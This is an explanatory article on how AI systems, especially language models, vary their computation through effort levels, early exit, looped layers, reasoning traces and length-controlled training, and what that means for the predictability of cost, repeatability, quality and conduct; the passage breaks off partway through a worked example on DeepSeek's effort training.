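# Variable Computation and Adjustable Processing Speed in AI Systems, and What They Mean for Predictability

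## What does it mean for an AI system to vary its computation?

Variable computation, also called adaptive computation, means using different numbers of arithmetic operations for different inputs, steps or tasks. For example, a chess program can search longer in a difficult position, and a chatbot can answer one question immediately but write several pages of working before answering the next. This saves work on easy tasks and leaves more for hard ones, but it also means that two requests to the same system can differ widely in how long they take, how much they cost and how the system approaches them. Separately, many systems can do the same work faster or slower.

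Most recent work on variable computation concerns language models. The way they produce text explains why their computation is so even by default and how it can vary.

### From text to arithmetic

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Software replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary before the model receives it. The model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that represents a token, multiplies it by large tables of numbers called parameters, or weights, and passes the result to the next layer. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

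A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers. It produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and starts the next pass. Hallie (2026) explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that a 200-token response from one of Anthropic's models takes 200 passes.

The number of operations in a pass depends almost entirely on the number of parameters. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) therefore estimates about 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, excluding the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. This estimate is the same for every token, so a model does as much arithmetic to produce the next token after "the capital of France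 is" as it does to produce the decisive digit of a long calculation.

The rule is only approximate, because attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues give this as a second term, 2 × layers × context length × width, where the context is the text so far and the width is the length of the list that stands for a token. For a transformer of standard proportions, the ratio of the second term to the first is the context length divided by twelve times the width. With a width of 4,096, a context of 1,000 tokens adds about 2 percent to the computation per token, and 8,000 tokens add about 16 percent. The two terms become equal near 49,000 tokens. Later tokens in a long text therefore take more computation because more text precedes them, not because they are more difficult.

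Many large models are mixtures of experts, whose layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, N must include only the active parameters. Qwen3-235B-A22B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion parameters and activates 22 billion for each token. That comes to 44 billion operations per token by the calculation in *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), a paper on using language models to make decisions. Different tokens go through different blocks, but the amount of computation per token ordinarily stays the same.

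Some networks can vary the computation per token by taking an answer from an intermediate layer (early exit) or applying the same layers repeatedly (looped models). Varying the number of tokens is more common. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes to work through a task before it answers. The model generates this text in the same loop as the answer, and Hallie notes that Anthropic bills tokens from both at the same rate. The trace becomes part of the input to every later pass, so each step can build on earlier ones.

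The compute needed to generate a whole response is then roughly 2 × active parameters × tokens generated. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a study of how to train models to answer concisely, uses this product to compare how much compute models use. When the number of active parameters is fixed, the estimate varies only with the number of tokens generated.

### The amount of computation and the speed of serving

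A model with 30 billion active parameters needs about 60 billion operations per token. The table shows the total computation and the wait for a 200-token answer from such a model, with and without 8,000 tokens of thinking beforehand. It gives the wait for a server that delivers 80 tokens per second and for one twice as fast. The figures leave out the time to read the prompt and the extra computation for attention.

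| | Tokens generated | Operations | Wait at 80 tokens per second | Wait at 160 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 200 | 12 trillion | 2.5 seconds | 1.25 seconds |
| Answer after thinking | 8,200 | 492 trillion | about 102 seconds | about 51 seconds |

Thinking multiplies both the number of operations and the wait by 41. Doubling the serving speed halves the wait but doesn't change the number of operations. You therefore can't infer how much a model has thought from latency alone (the time between sending a request and receiving the answer), because a wait of 51 seconds may mean 8,200 tokens from the fast server or 4,100 from the slow one.

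Why can the same model run at different speeds at all? Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts from the simplest case: a model without experts, on a single chip, handling short texts. To produce the next token the chip has to read all the parameters from its memory. It also has to do the arithmetic for every request in the batch, meaning the group of requests that it serves side by side. The two jobs overlap, so the slower one sets the pace:

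time per token = the larger of (bytes per parameter × N ÷ memory bandwidth) and (2 × N × batch size ÷ operations per second)

Suppose that each of the 30 billion parameters takes up two bytes, and that the chip reads 4.8 trillion bytes and performs 960 trillion operations a second. Reading the parameters takes 12.5 milliseconds, which would give a speed of 80 tokens per second. The arithmetic for one request takes only about a sixteenth of a millisecond, so the chip can serve 200 requests at once before arithmetic takes longer than reading. With 20 requests in the batch, each user still gets 80 tokens per second, but each token takes ten times as much chip time as it would in a batch of 200. With 400 requests, each user gets only 40 tokens per second, and each token takes the same chip time as in a batch of 200.

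To go faster than 80, the operator can split the model over several chips. This divides both the reading and the arithmetic among them, but the chips must now exchange results within every layer, and the delay this causes grows with the number of chips. In Erdil's model, speed therefore peaks at some number of chips, and adding more slows the system down. In a simplified version, which assumes unlimited network bandwidth and an AI model large enough to be worth spreading over many chips, a token at the top speed costs about three times as much as one at the cheapest setting, although the AI model's own arithmetic is still 60 billion operations.

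A company can sell speed as a separate option. Anthropic's documentation page *Fast mode* describes a setting that produces up to 2.5 times the usual output tokens per second from the same model, at a higher price and with no change in capabilities. Developers turn it on in one field of a request. They use a different field to set the effort level, such as low or high, which guides how much the model thinks.

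### Who decides the amount

Before any request arrives, the designer chooses the number of layers, trains the model to respond to effort levels, and picks a default level for people who never change the setting. Anthropic's documentation page *Steering thinking* lists the default as high for most Claude models but medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

Users may be able to adjust the amount of computation themselves. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a slider that lets Plus and Pro subscribers choose how much thought goes into each response, and a "Think" button for free users.

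The user may choose an effort level, but the model often determines how much thinking to do within it. Anthropic describes Claude as assessing each request and then thinking at length, briefly or not at all, so a conversation can include some turns with a reasoning trace and some without. No effort level guarantees a trace. The model determines how much to think through its ordinary generation process, without a separate mechanism. The effort level is part of its input, and training has shaped the weights so that this input makes further thinking more or less likely. Hallie points out that the number of tokens can vary a lot even for the same prompt.

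The server can also vary the amount of computation by choosing which model receives the request, since a larger model uses more operations per token. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) describes a service that picks a model based on the request's complexity and which models are available at that moment. A programmer who asks the same question at a busy hour and at a quiet one could get different models. OpenAI has used both arrangements side by side. In *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, the software developer Willison quotes the company's explanation that GPT-5.1 Instant could decide when to think before responding, while GPT-5.1 Auto routed each query to a model.

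These powers overlap on a single request. A user may choose a high level and still get a short trace because the question was easy. A developer can cap the total number of tokens, which is the only limit the model cannot exceed. This cap is crude because it cuts the response off wherever it happens to be, even in the middle of the trace.

### Anytime and contract algorithms

In the 1980s, researchers in planning, the branch of AI that works out what a machine should do next, were already studying how long a machine should think before acting. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) imagine a robot beside a conveyor belt. Somebody puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals behind a partition, and the robot has to classify each object after it clears the partition and before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses its image of an object,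 the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. But a correct answer that comes too late is as bad as none, and the robot has less time for each object if the belt speeds up or several objects come at once.

Dean and Boddy proposed a class of procedures they named anytime algorithms. Such an algorithm can stop at any moment and still return some answer, which improves in a well-behaved way as the running time grows. It should also be possible to suspend and resume the algorithm with almost no overhead. Newton's method for finding a square root is a familiar example, since every round gives a usable estimate and further rounds bring it closer to the true value. Dean and Boddy contrasted these algorithms with "one-shot" procedures, which give no answer until a fixed time has passed and don't improve it after that.

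A performance profile is a curve showing how the value of an answer changes with deliberation time. The robot must know these profiles beforehand to divide its thinking time well among the objects on the belt. If each extra moment improves an answer less than the moment before, a good strategy is to give the next slice of time to the object whose answer would improve most.

Later researchers split the class in two. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) calls an algorithm interruptible if it can be asked for a solution at any time. A contract algorithm must be given its total running time in advance. It can fit its work to the deadline, but it may have no solution if someone stops it early. Running a contract algorithm repeatedly, with more time for each run, makes it interruptible. Suppose the runs last one, two, four and eight seconds.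 An interruption after 14 seconds stops the last run one second before it finishes, so the best available answer comes from the four-second run. The other ten seconds of work serve only to make the algorithm interruptible.

Language models that write reasoning traces fit neither definition well. If a cap stops the model mid-trace, there may be no answer to return, so the model isn't interruptible in Dean and Boddy's sense. A thinking budget, a number of tokens allotted to the trace, resembles a contract, but an effort level does not, because it doesn't fix that number. Dean and Boddy could make steady improvement with time part of their definition, but researchers have to measure whether a language model improves this way.

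### Four senses of predictability

For Dean and Boddy's robot, the performance profile gave the expected quality of an answer for any amount of thinking. A language model's design does not provide such a curve. "Predictable" also has several meanings, and a system can be predictable in one sense but not in another.

Predictability can mean knowing, before sending a request, how long the answer will take and how much it will cost. In the worked example, the difference between 2.5 and 102 seconds came entirely from the length of the trace. If the model determines that length as it writes, the user learns it only afterwards. A hard cap on length sets only an upper limit on time and cost.

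Repeatability is a different property. A repeatable system gives the same answer each time it gets the same request at the same setting. Language models usually draw each token at random from the likely ones, so two runs can differ at a single token and then end up with different lengths and conclusions. A repeatable system can still make the same mistake every time.

Predicting quality means predicting how good the answers will be for a given kind of task and amount of computation. This sense of predictability is the closest to a performance profile, and it usually concerns rates. Someone may know quite reliably that a model gets nine in ten problems of some kind right without knowing which ones it will get wrong. A tight cap on tokens makes cost easier to predict, but it may make quality harder to predict if it cuts off some answers but not others.

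The remaining sense is whether a system's conduct stays the same when the amount of thinking changes. Conduct includes behavior that a score for correct answers may not capture, such as whether the system asks before it acts, refuses a harmful request or reports honestly on its own work. Some differences in conduct are deliberate. According to Hallie, Claude at low effort tends to ask the user for more context instead of spending tokens to work something out, while at higher effort it reads more files and runs more tests before returning to the user. A company might therefore test a coding assistant at low effort, see it stop and ask, and then deploy it at a higher effort setting where it continues without asking.

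## How can a network spend more or less computation on one step?

Most large language models still use the same amount of computation for every token, as Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*. To vary the amount, a network has to skip or repeat some of its layers, and it needs a rule for when to stop. Researchers have tried such rules for a decade, and the looped models of 2025 and 2026 reuse parts of the older designs.

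### Adaptive Computation Time

Before transformers, models for text were usually recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads its input one element at a time and keeps a state, a list of numbers that holds information about what it has read. Normally it updates the state once for each element and produces an output. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) lets the network update its state several times before moving on to the next element. Every update uses the same weights, so extra updates add computation but no parameters.

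A halting unit, which is one additional output, determines how many updates the network makes. It turns the current state into a number between 0 and 1. The network adds up these halting values and stops when the sum reaches 0.99. The threshold is slightly below 1 so that the network can stop after one update. A single halting value never quite reaches 1, so a threshold of exactly 1 would force at least two updates on every element.

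Suppose the halting values are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The sum is 0.7 after two updates and 1.2 after three, so the network stops at the third. It then gives each update a weight, and the weights must add up to 1. The first two updates keep their halting values, 0.3 and 0.4, as weights. The third gets the remainder, 1 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.3, instead of its own 0.5. The final output is the weighted average of the three updates' outputs. If these were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the result would be 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.57. The network averages its three states with the same weights and carries the result to the next element.

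The network averages its outputs, rather than using only the last one, so that training can adjust how many updates it makes. Training changes a network's weights in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss, which measures the network's error. The number of updates changes only by whole numbers, such as from three to two, so it can't be used to calculate that direction. The averaging weights change smoothly with the halting values, so it is possible to calculate whether relying more on an early update would reduce the error.

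Without a further constraint, training would push the network towards as many updates as possible. Graves therefore added a time penalty to the loss:

total loss = error + τ × (number of updates + remainder, summed over the sequence)

In the example, the sum in brackets is 3 + 0.3 = 3.3. Raising the first or second halting value by 0.1 lowers the remainder by 0.1, so the penalty pushes the early values up until two updates are enough. When Graves penalized the expected number of updates instead, training produced networks that kept this number close to one while still running many updates. Their first halting value was just below the threshold, so nearly all the weight fell on the first update, but the numbers in the final state were so large that it still dominated the average.

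The constant τ sets how heavily training penalizes computation. Graves found the network's behavior "quite sensitive" to it, with no obvious way to choose a good value. In one test, the network received 64 numbers at once, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and had to determine whether the number of 1s was odd. With a single update, networks got about 40 percent wrong, where guessing would get 50 percent wrong. With adaptive updates and τ at 0.03 or less, the mean error fell below 5 percent. But at low penalties, networks that differed only in their random starting weights settled on widely different numbers of updates, so a designer who sets τ doesn't know how much computation the trained network will use. On a sorting task, the best networks cut the error from about 12 percent to 6 percent but used roughly nine times as much computation.

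The networks in these tests could both make more updates per input and vary the number. *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto, 2018) separated the two effects by removing the halting unit and repeating every input a fixed number of times. On the odd-or-even task, a network with two updates per input reached 98 percent accuracy after 22,000 training steps. The fastest adaptive network to do so needed 53,000 steps and averaged 1.81 updates. On a task of adding numbers, three fixed updates were enough, while the successful adaptive network with the fewest updates averaged 5.08. The adaptive version solved addition at only two of the four penalties on updates that were tried. It failed at the highest penalty, where it made about one update per input, and at the lowest, where it made about twelve.

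On these two tasks, repeating the update improved accuracy, but varying the number of repeats did not improve it further. A fixed number still has to suit the task, since two updates solved the first task but not addition. Fojo and colleagues point out that τ also has to suit the task, and that a number of repeats is easier to interpret than τ.

### Early exit

A transformer can save computation by stopping before its last layer, since the answer may already be clear. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) presents CALM, an early-exit system built on Google's T5 model. T5 has one stack of layers that reads the input and another, of eight layers, that writes the output. After each output layer, CALM computes a confidence score for the token it would produce at that point. If the score reaches a threshold, CALM outputs the token and skips the remaining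 layers.

"Confident Adaptive Language Modeling" tested three scores for deciding when a token can skip the remaining layers. The first is the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest tokens. Suppose the threshold is 0.8. If the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.30 after layer 2, the score is 0.25 and the token continues. If they are 0.92 and 0.03 after layer 3, the score is 0.89 and the token exits. The second score measures how similar the token's state is to its state one layer earlier, on the assumption that a state that has stopped changing needs no more processing. The third comes from a small classifier trained to predict whether the current layer's top choice matches the final layer's. The probability gap generally allowed the earliest exits for a given output quality.

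A threshold for single tokens doesn't tell anyone how good a whole summary or translation will be, because one changed token can alter everything after it. CALM sets the threshold by a statistical test on complete outputs. The user first states a tolerance δ. For example, the early-exit output may differ from the full model's by at most 0.1 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The procedure then starts with a strict threshold and lowers it in steps of, say, 0.05. At each step it runs the system on n sample prompts and calculates how surprising the measured difference would be if the true average were above the tolerance. The simplest version of the test is

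p = exp(−2n × (δ − measured difference)²)

With 1,000 prompts and a measured difference of 0.05, p is about 0.007, so the threshold passes at the 5 percent level. With 100 prompts and the same difference, p is about 0.61, so the threshold fails. Schuster and colleagues used a tighter formula in practice. The search ends at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. If none passes, the full model runs every time.

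The guarantee holds with 95 percent confidence and applies to the average over prompts like those in the sample. A single summary can still differ from the full model's by much more than 0.1, and nobody knows beforehand how many layers a given token will use. The guarantee no longer holds if users start sending a different kind of prompt.

Early exit also leaves later tokens without some of the states they need for attention. At layer 6, for example, attention uses earlier tokens' states from layer 5, but a token that exited at layer 3 has no state there. CALM copies the exit layer's state to all the skipped layers, and each of those layers computes its own attention keys and values from the copy. To test the copying by itself, Schuster and colleagues used an ideal exit rule that picked the first layer whose top prediction matched the last layer's. This rule can't save computation in practice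 because it requires running every layer. Under it, tokens exited after 1.53 layers on average, and the summaries scored 38.24, compared with 38.32 for the full model, on a measure of overlap with a reference summary. When they instead copied the exit layer's keys and values, the score fell to 23.02. A layer can apparently use a state from a lower layer, but only if it processes that state with its own weights.

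### A fixed total with a varying allocation

With a halting unit or a confidence threshold, the total computation depends on the input. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) fixes the total and lets the network learn how to distribute it. In some layers, a small component called a router gives each token a score. Only the k tokens with the highest scores go through the layer's attention and feed-forward parts, and the others pass to the next layer unchanged. For each chosen token, the network multiplies the layer's result by the router's score before adding it to the token's state. The score therefore affects the loss, so training can improve the router along with the rest of the network.

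The best version processed 256 of every 2,048 tokens, or 12.5 percent, in every other layer, and all tokens in the layers between. On average, each layer therefore processes about 56 percent as many tokens as in an ordinary transformer with the same layers. Since k, the number of tokens selected, never changes, the designer can calculate the total computation before seeing any text. The router's scores determine only which tokens are processed. A token can also skip a layer and rejoin at a later one, which early exit does not allow. One such model, with 220 million parameters, slightly outperformed the best ordinary transformer for the same training computation, and each training step ran more than 60 percent faster. Choosing the tokens at random gave drastically worse results.

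The fixed total requires the whole sequence to be available at once, as it is in training. When a model generates text, later tokens don't exist yet, so the model can't compare the current one with them to determine whether it is in the top 12.5 percent. Raposo and colleagues trained a small predictor to estimate this from the current token's state. It soon reached at least 97 percent accuracy, and switching to it barely changed performance on 500 million tokens of unseen text. Because the model now decides on each token separately, the share it processes can vary between answers, though it should stay near 12.5 percent over a large body of text.

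Several methods developed after the original design also select tokens in groups of a fixed size. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) lists examples, including *Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025), which combines this selection with looping.

### Looped models

The layers that a looped model repeats are called its core, and some models have a few ordinary layers before and after it. If a 24-layer core runs four times, each token passes through 96 layers, but the model stores parameters for only 24. Looping is the transformer's version of Graves's repeated updates. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports that accuracy grows with the logarithm of total depth, for looped and ordinary models alike. Each doubling of the loops therefore raises accuracy by about the same amount but requires twice as much additional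 computation as the previous doubling.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two looped models called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. They started with eight loops, but the loss repeatedly jumped, so they cut the number to four. The finished models can run with any number of loops. The table gives the smaller model's percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. It also gives the percentage on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, for a version of the larger model trained to write reasoning traces.

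| Loops | 1.4B model, MMLU | 2.6B reasoning model, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 52.0 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 70.3 |
| 4 (as in training) | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 56.3 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 39.0 |

The logarithmic rule evidently doesn't extend past the depth used in training. An operator who raised the loop count from four to eight would double the computation but lower the AIME score by 26 points.

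Ouro can also vary the number of loops for each token. After each loop, an exit gate, a later version of Graves's halting unit, gives the probability of stopping there if the token has got that far. Suppose these probabilities are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for the first three loops. The cumulative probability of having stopped is then 0.1 after one loop, 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46 after two, and 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.73 after three. The token exits at the first loop where this cumulative probability reaches a threshold chosen by the operator. With a threshold of 0.4 it exits after two loops, with 0.5 after three, and with 0.9 it goes through all four. The model chooses the exit without random sampling, and it uses only the state from the exit loop instead of Graves's weighted average.

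The time penalty has changed too. Zhu and colleagues found that training tends to push the gate towards always using the last loop. Later loops make smaller errors at first, so the gate gives more probability to them. They then receive more of the training signal and improve further. To counteract this, the researchers added a term to the loss that rewards spreading probability over the loops. In a second stage, they froze the language model and trained only the gate to continue when another loop would noticeably reduce the error on that token. With this gate, the smaller model scored about 66 percent on MMLU at an average of 2.5 loops, not far below its score with all four. An untrained rule that stops when the state changes little from one loop to the next came within one or two points of the trained gate at moderate compute budgets. This rule is similar to one of CALM's confidence scores.

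Ouro can also use CALM's way of filling in missing states. During generation, it can keep only each token's attention entries from the last loop and use them for every loop. This takes a quarter of the memory and left its score on a test of school mathematics at 78.9 percent. Keeping the entries from the first loop instead reduced the score to 18.7 percent. Reusing entries while the model processed the prompt lowered the score by more than ten points.

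Moosa and colleagues compared a gate that decides after each loop whether to stop with one that sets the number of loops for each token before the first. Setting the number early makes the amount of computation for a token known before most of it is done. In their tests, however, the gate that decided after each loop needed fewer loops for the same performance, because it could use the results of earlier loops. This result does not show whether either gate gives more loops to harder tokens. With both gates, the loops leave no text for a monitor to read.

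A gate can vary the number of loops when the model is in use even if every token ran the same number of loops during training. In *LT2*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the number of loops fixed throughout pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, and gave three reasons. Adaptive halting can make the average number of loops shift suddenly during training. Small changes in the time penalty can make the model stop after one loop on every token or always run to the limit, which is Graves's problem on a larger scale. And when tokens in the same batch stop at different loops, the hardware must either wait for the slowest token or run specially written software.

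### Why saved operations need not save time

Suppose a model with 32 layers processes a batch of four tokens from different requests, which exit after layers 8, 12, 16 and 32. Together they pass through 68 layers instead of 128, which saves 47 percent of the operations, ignoring the computation needed to decide when to exit. But if the server must finish the whole batch before it starts on the next tokens, it still runs all 32 layers and saves no time. The first token is ready after a quarter of that time and has to wait for the last.

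Removing each token from the batch as it exits saves little time unless the batch is large enough that arithmetic limits the speed. In Erdil's model of serving, a small batch spends most of its time reading the parameters from memory, and the chip has to read all of layer 20 whether one token needs it or four. From layer 17 onwards, the batch therefore takes almost as long with one token as it would with all four.

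The server could instead fill the free places with new tokens. In an ordinary transformer this fails because a new token must start at layer 1 while the others are at, say, layer 9, which has different parameters. In a looped model, a token on its first loop and one on its third use the same parameters, so they can share a batch. Schwethelm and colleagues built a scheduler that replaces finished tokens with waiting ones after each loop. To keep the chip from idling while the software forms the next batch, they let each exit decision take effect one loop late, which they found did not reduce accuracy. On the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro, the scheduler delivered 1.32 to 1.53 times as many tokens per second as running all four loops for every token. That was 96 to 99 percent of the estimated maximum for the exits that occurred.

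If tokens use 2.5 of 4 loops on average, generation can run at most 4 ÷ 2.5 = 1.6 times as fast. The scheduler doesn't speed up reading the prompt, which took between 4 and 36 percent of the chip's time in these tests. At 36 percent, a 1.6-fold gain in generation would make the whole job only about 1.3 times as fast. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, has half of its layers outside the core, and every new token must pass through some of them before it can take a free place. For Huginn, removing finished tokens without filling their places worked better than refilling.

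A network can also run faster while doing more arithmetic. When CALM summarized news articles with a tolerance of 0.25, it used 2.62 of its eight layers per token and ran about 2.6 times as fast. But it did roughly twice as much arithmetic in the writing layers, because it had to score the entire vocabulary after every layer to calculate the probability gap. The chip can do this scoring while it runs the next layer, so the scoring added little time. On short answers to questions, CALM used barely more than one layer per token but ran only 1.9 times as fast, because reading the question took much of the time.

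The batching problem has affected which models researchers can train, as well as how fast those models run. Zhu and colleagues tried to improve Ouro by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training favors the successful ones. The standard serving programs that generate these answers quickly are designed for models in which every token takes the same path through the network, so they did not work with early exits. The researchers tried two workarounds, but neither improved the model.

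Another solution is to vary the number of loops by kind of token, so that the number is set before the server forms the batch. *Not All Loops Cost the Same* (Du, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses one loop count for the prompt and a higher one for generated tokens. The last token of the prompt also gets the higher count, because it produces the first word of the answer. With 16 loops on the prompt and 32 on the answer, Huginn answered 1.87 times as many questions per second as with 32 on both, and its accuracy fell by only 0.09 points. The prompts were long and the answers very short, which suits the method. On the same kind of task, a looped version of the language model OLMo gained little from separate counts, and using four loops for every token gave the best speed at acceptable accuracy.

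For OLMo, Du and colleagues added a controller that lowers the prompt's loop count when the server is busy, based on how long the oldest unanswered request has been waiting. Prompts get four loops when that wait is up to a quarter of a second. The count falls to three at a little over 0.4 seconds and to two at about 0.8. In two tests with different traffic patterns, accuracy was 0.9 and 1.4 points higher than with the best fixed count that also started every answer within a second. The controller cannot check whether answers are still correct. Computation also depends on server load rather than on the user's request, so the same question can go through four loops on a quiet server and two on a busy one. If the server processes a long prompt in several pieces, the count can change partway through.

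## How do language models think for longer or shorter on a task?

A looped model adds computation within a forward pass, while a reasoning trace adds more forward passes. An ordinary transformer can therefore vary its computation by generating a longer or shorter trace, without any change to its layers.

The extra passes help because they run one after another. In a model with 60 layers, an intermediate result can go through at most 60 stages of processing before the model has to produce a token. A calculation with more dependent steps than that won't fit into one pass. But if the model writes an intermediate result into the trace, the next pass can read it at the bottom layer and continue from there. Only the chosen token gets from the top of one pass to the bottom of the next, whereas a looped core carries its whole state over to the next loop.

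### Training on checkable answers

OpenAI's o1 popularized models that write a reasoning trace before they answer. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, and published its training recipe. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) summarizes the recipe. The model trains on problems whose answers software can check, such as math problems with known answers and programming problems with tests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0, with a separate reward for the right format. The content of the trace isn't rewarded, and when DeepSeek tried rewarding intermediate steps too, it found that this didn't help. Rewarding only the outcome was enough for the model to learn to work in steps, backtrack and correct itself.

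GRPO, a common training method, has the model answer each problem several times and compares the answers. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight answers are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones are 0.25 below. Training makes the tokens in the above-average answers more likely and the tokens in the others less likely. If reasoning traces in which the model checks its work lead to correct answers more often, the model learns to check more often and its traces get longer.

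Some of the growth in length can come from the training formula. The original version of GRPO divides each answer's influence by its length, so each token in an 8,000-token wrong answer is penalized an eighth as much as it would be in a 1,000-token one. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) cite earlier work that attributes runaway length to this division, and they weight all tokens equally instead. A long trace therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the problem needed one.

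A model can also learn to write traces by imitation. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 questions, with traces and answers written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 from 26.7 to 50 percent. They suspect the model already had the ability from pre-training and the examples only activated it.

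### Token caps and budget forcing

The strictest control is a cap on tokens, which the serving software enforces whatever the model is doing. In Anthropic's interface, the cap covers both the trace and the answer, even if the user never sees the trace. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, a trace of 4,000 leaves 96 for the answer. Anthropic's documentation page *Effort* therefore recommends a large cap at the higher effort levels, and suggests starting at 64,000 tokens for Claude Opus 5 at its top two levels.

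In budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced, software outside the model also counts tokens, but it lets the model answer once the limit is reached. The software inserts the marker that normally ends the reasoning, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model then gives its best answer so far. This brings a reasoning model closer to Dean and Boddy's interruptible algorithm, since stopping it early still produces an answer, though not necessarily a good one.

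The same method can lengthen a trace. If the model produces the end marker too soon, the software removes it and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model goes through "raspberry" letter by letter, skips one and counts two r's. After the inserted "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

Inserting "Wait" repeatedly raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 15 problems (50 percent) to 17 (about 57 percent). The gain flattened out by the sixth insertion, and suppressing the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. With "Wait" inserted twice, the model solved one more AIME problem than with no insertions, while "Hmm" and "Alternatively" made no difference. These gains are weak evidence of better accuracy because the test has so few problems. There is much stronger evidence that the method controls how long the model thinks, because the software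 sets a limit that the model can't exceed.

Asking for a length in the prompt worked poorly on the same model. When Muennighoff and colleagues stated a maximum number of tokens, the model kept to it in only two of five test runs. They then stated a maximum number of steps, each of about 100 tokens. Lowering that maximum made the model write fewer but longer steps, so the total hardly changed. They concluded that their model could not reliably count tokens, even after they trained it to.

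### Training against a requested length

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to keep much closer to a requested length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, call their method length-controlled policy optimisation. They added a sentence such as "Think for 1000 tokens" to each mathematics problem, with a number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and put the length into the reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − α × |requested length − actual length|

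They set α to 0.0003. If the request is for 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of 1,500 tokens scores 1 − 0.0003 × 500 = 0.85, while a wrong answer of exactly 1,000 tokens scores 0. Correctness therefore matters more than length unless the model misses the target by more than about 3,300 tokens.

This reward also penalizes finishing early. A correct answer of 400 tokens earns only 0.82, so the model learns to keep writing on problems that it could solve in less. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a second version that treats the number as a maximum:

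reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × [α × (maximum length − actual length) + 0.5, limited to the range from 0 to 1]

With the same α and a maximum of 1,000 tokens, a correct answer earns 0.68 at 400 tokens, 0.5 at 1,000 and 0.35 at 1,500. The reward falls gradually past the maximum because a drop straight to zero would give training no signal about which way to improve. Training therefore strongly discourages the model from exceeding the maximum but doesn't prevent it.

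On mathematics, the exact version's average output length was within about 3 percent of the requested length. On other subjects, which this training did not cover, the error was 20 to 40 percent. These percentages compare the average length over a whole test with the target, so answers that are too long can cancel out answers that are too short, and a single answer can miss the target by more.

At 512 and 1,024 tokens, the trained model scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than the same base model under budget forcing. Aggarwal and Welleck attribute this partly to the fact that budget forcing often cuts the reasoning off mid-argument, while the trained model constructs a shorter argument from the start. The exact version scored about one point below a comparable model without length control. The maximum version closed that gap, often with as little as half the exact version's tokens.

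The South Korean company Naver used both rewards to train a larger product. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the model trained for about 300 steps on the exact reward, to learn length control, and then for about 100 steps on the maximum reward, to save tokens where possible. The requested lengths came from a list of five budgets between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens instead of a continuous range.

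### How one model learns several effort levels

An effort level names no number of tokens, so training can't penalize the distance from a target. Companies that publish their methods have solved this in different ways. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on the model of that name, describes charging a different price per token at each level. The software puts a line at the start of the prompt that states the effort as a number from 1 to 100. During training, the model answers each problem several times at several effort values, and the reward for each answer includes a deduction for length:

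deduction = the smaller of C and k(b) × reasoning tokens ÷ reference length

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − lowest b) ÷ τ)

Here b is the effort value, C is the largest possible deduction, k₀ sets the overall pressure to be brief, and τ sets how quickly that pressure falls as effort rises. DeepSeek doesn't give the constants, so this example uses made-up ones. Suppose the training levels are 25, 50, 75 and 100, τ is 25, k₀ is 0.4 and the reference length is 10,000 tokens. Suppose also that 5,000 more tokens of thinking would raise the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points, which adds 0.1 to the expected reward. The table shows whether the extra thinking is worthwhile.

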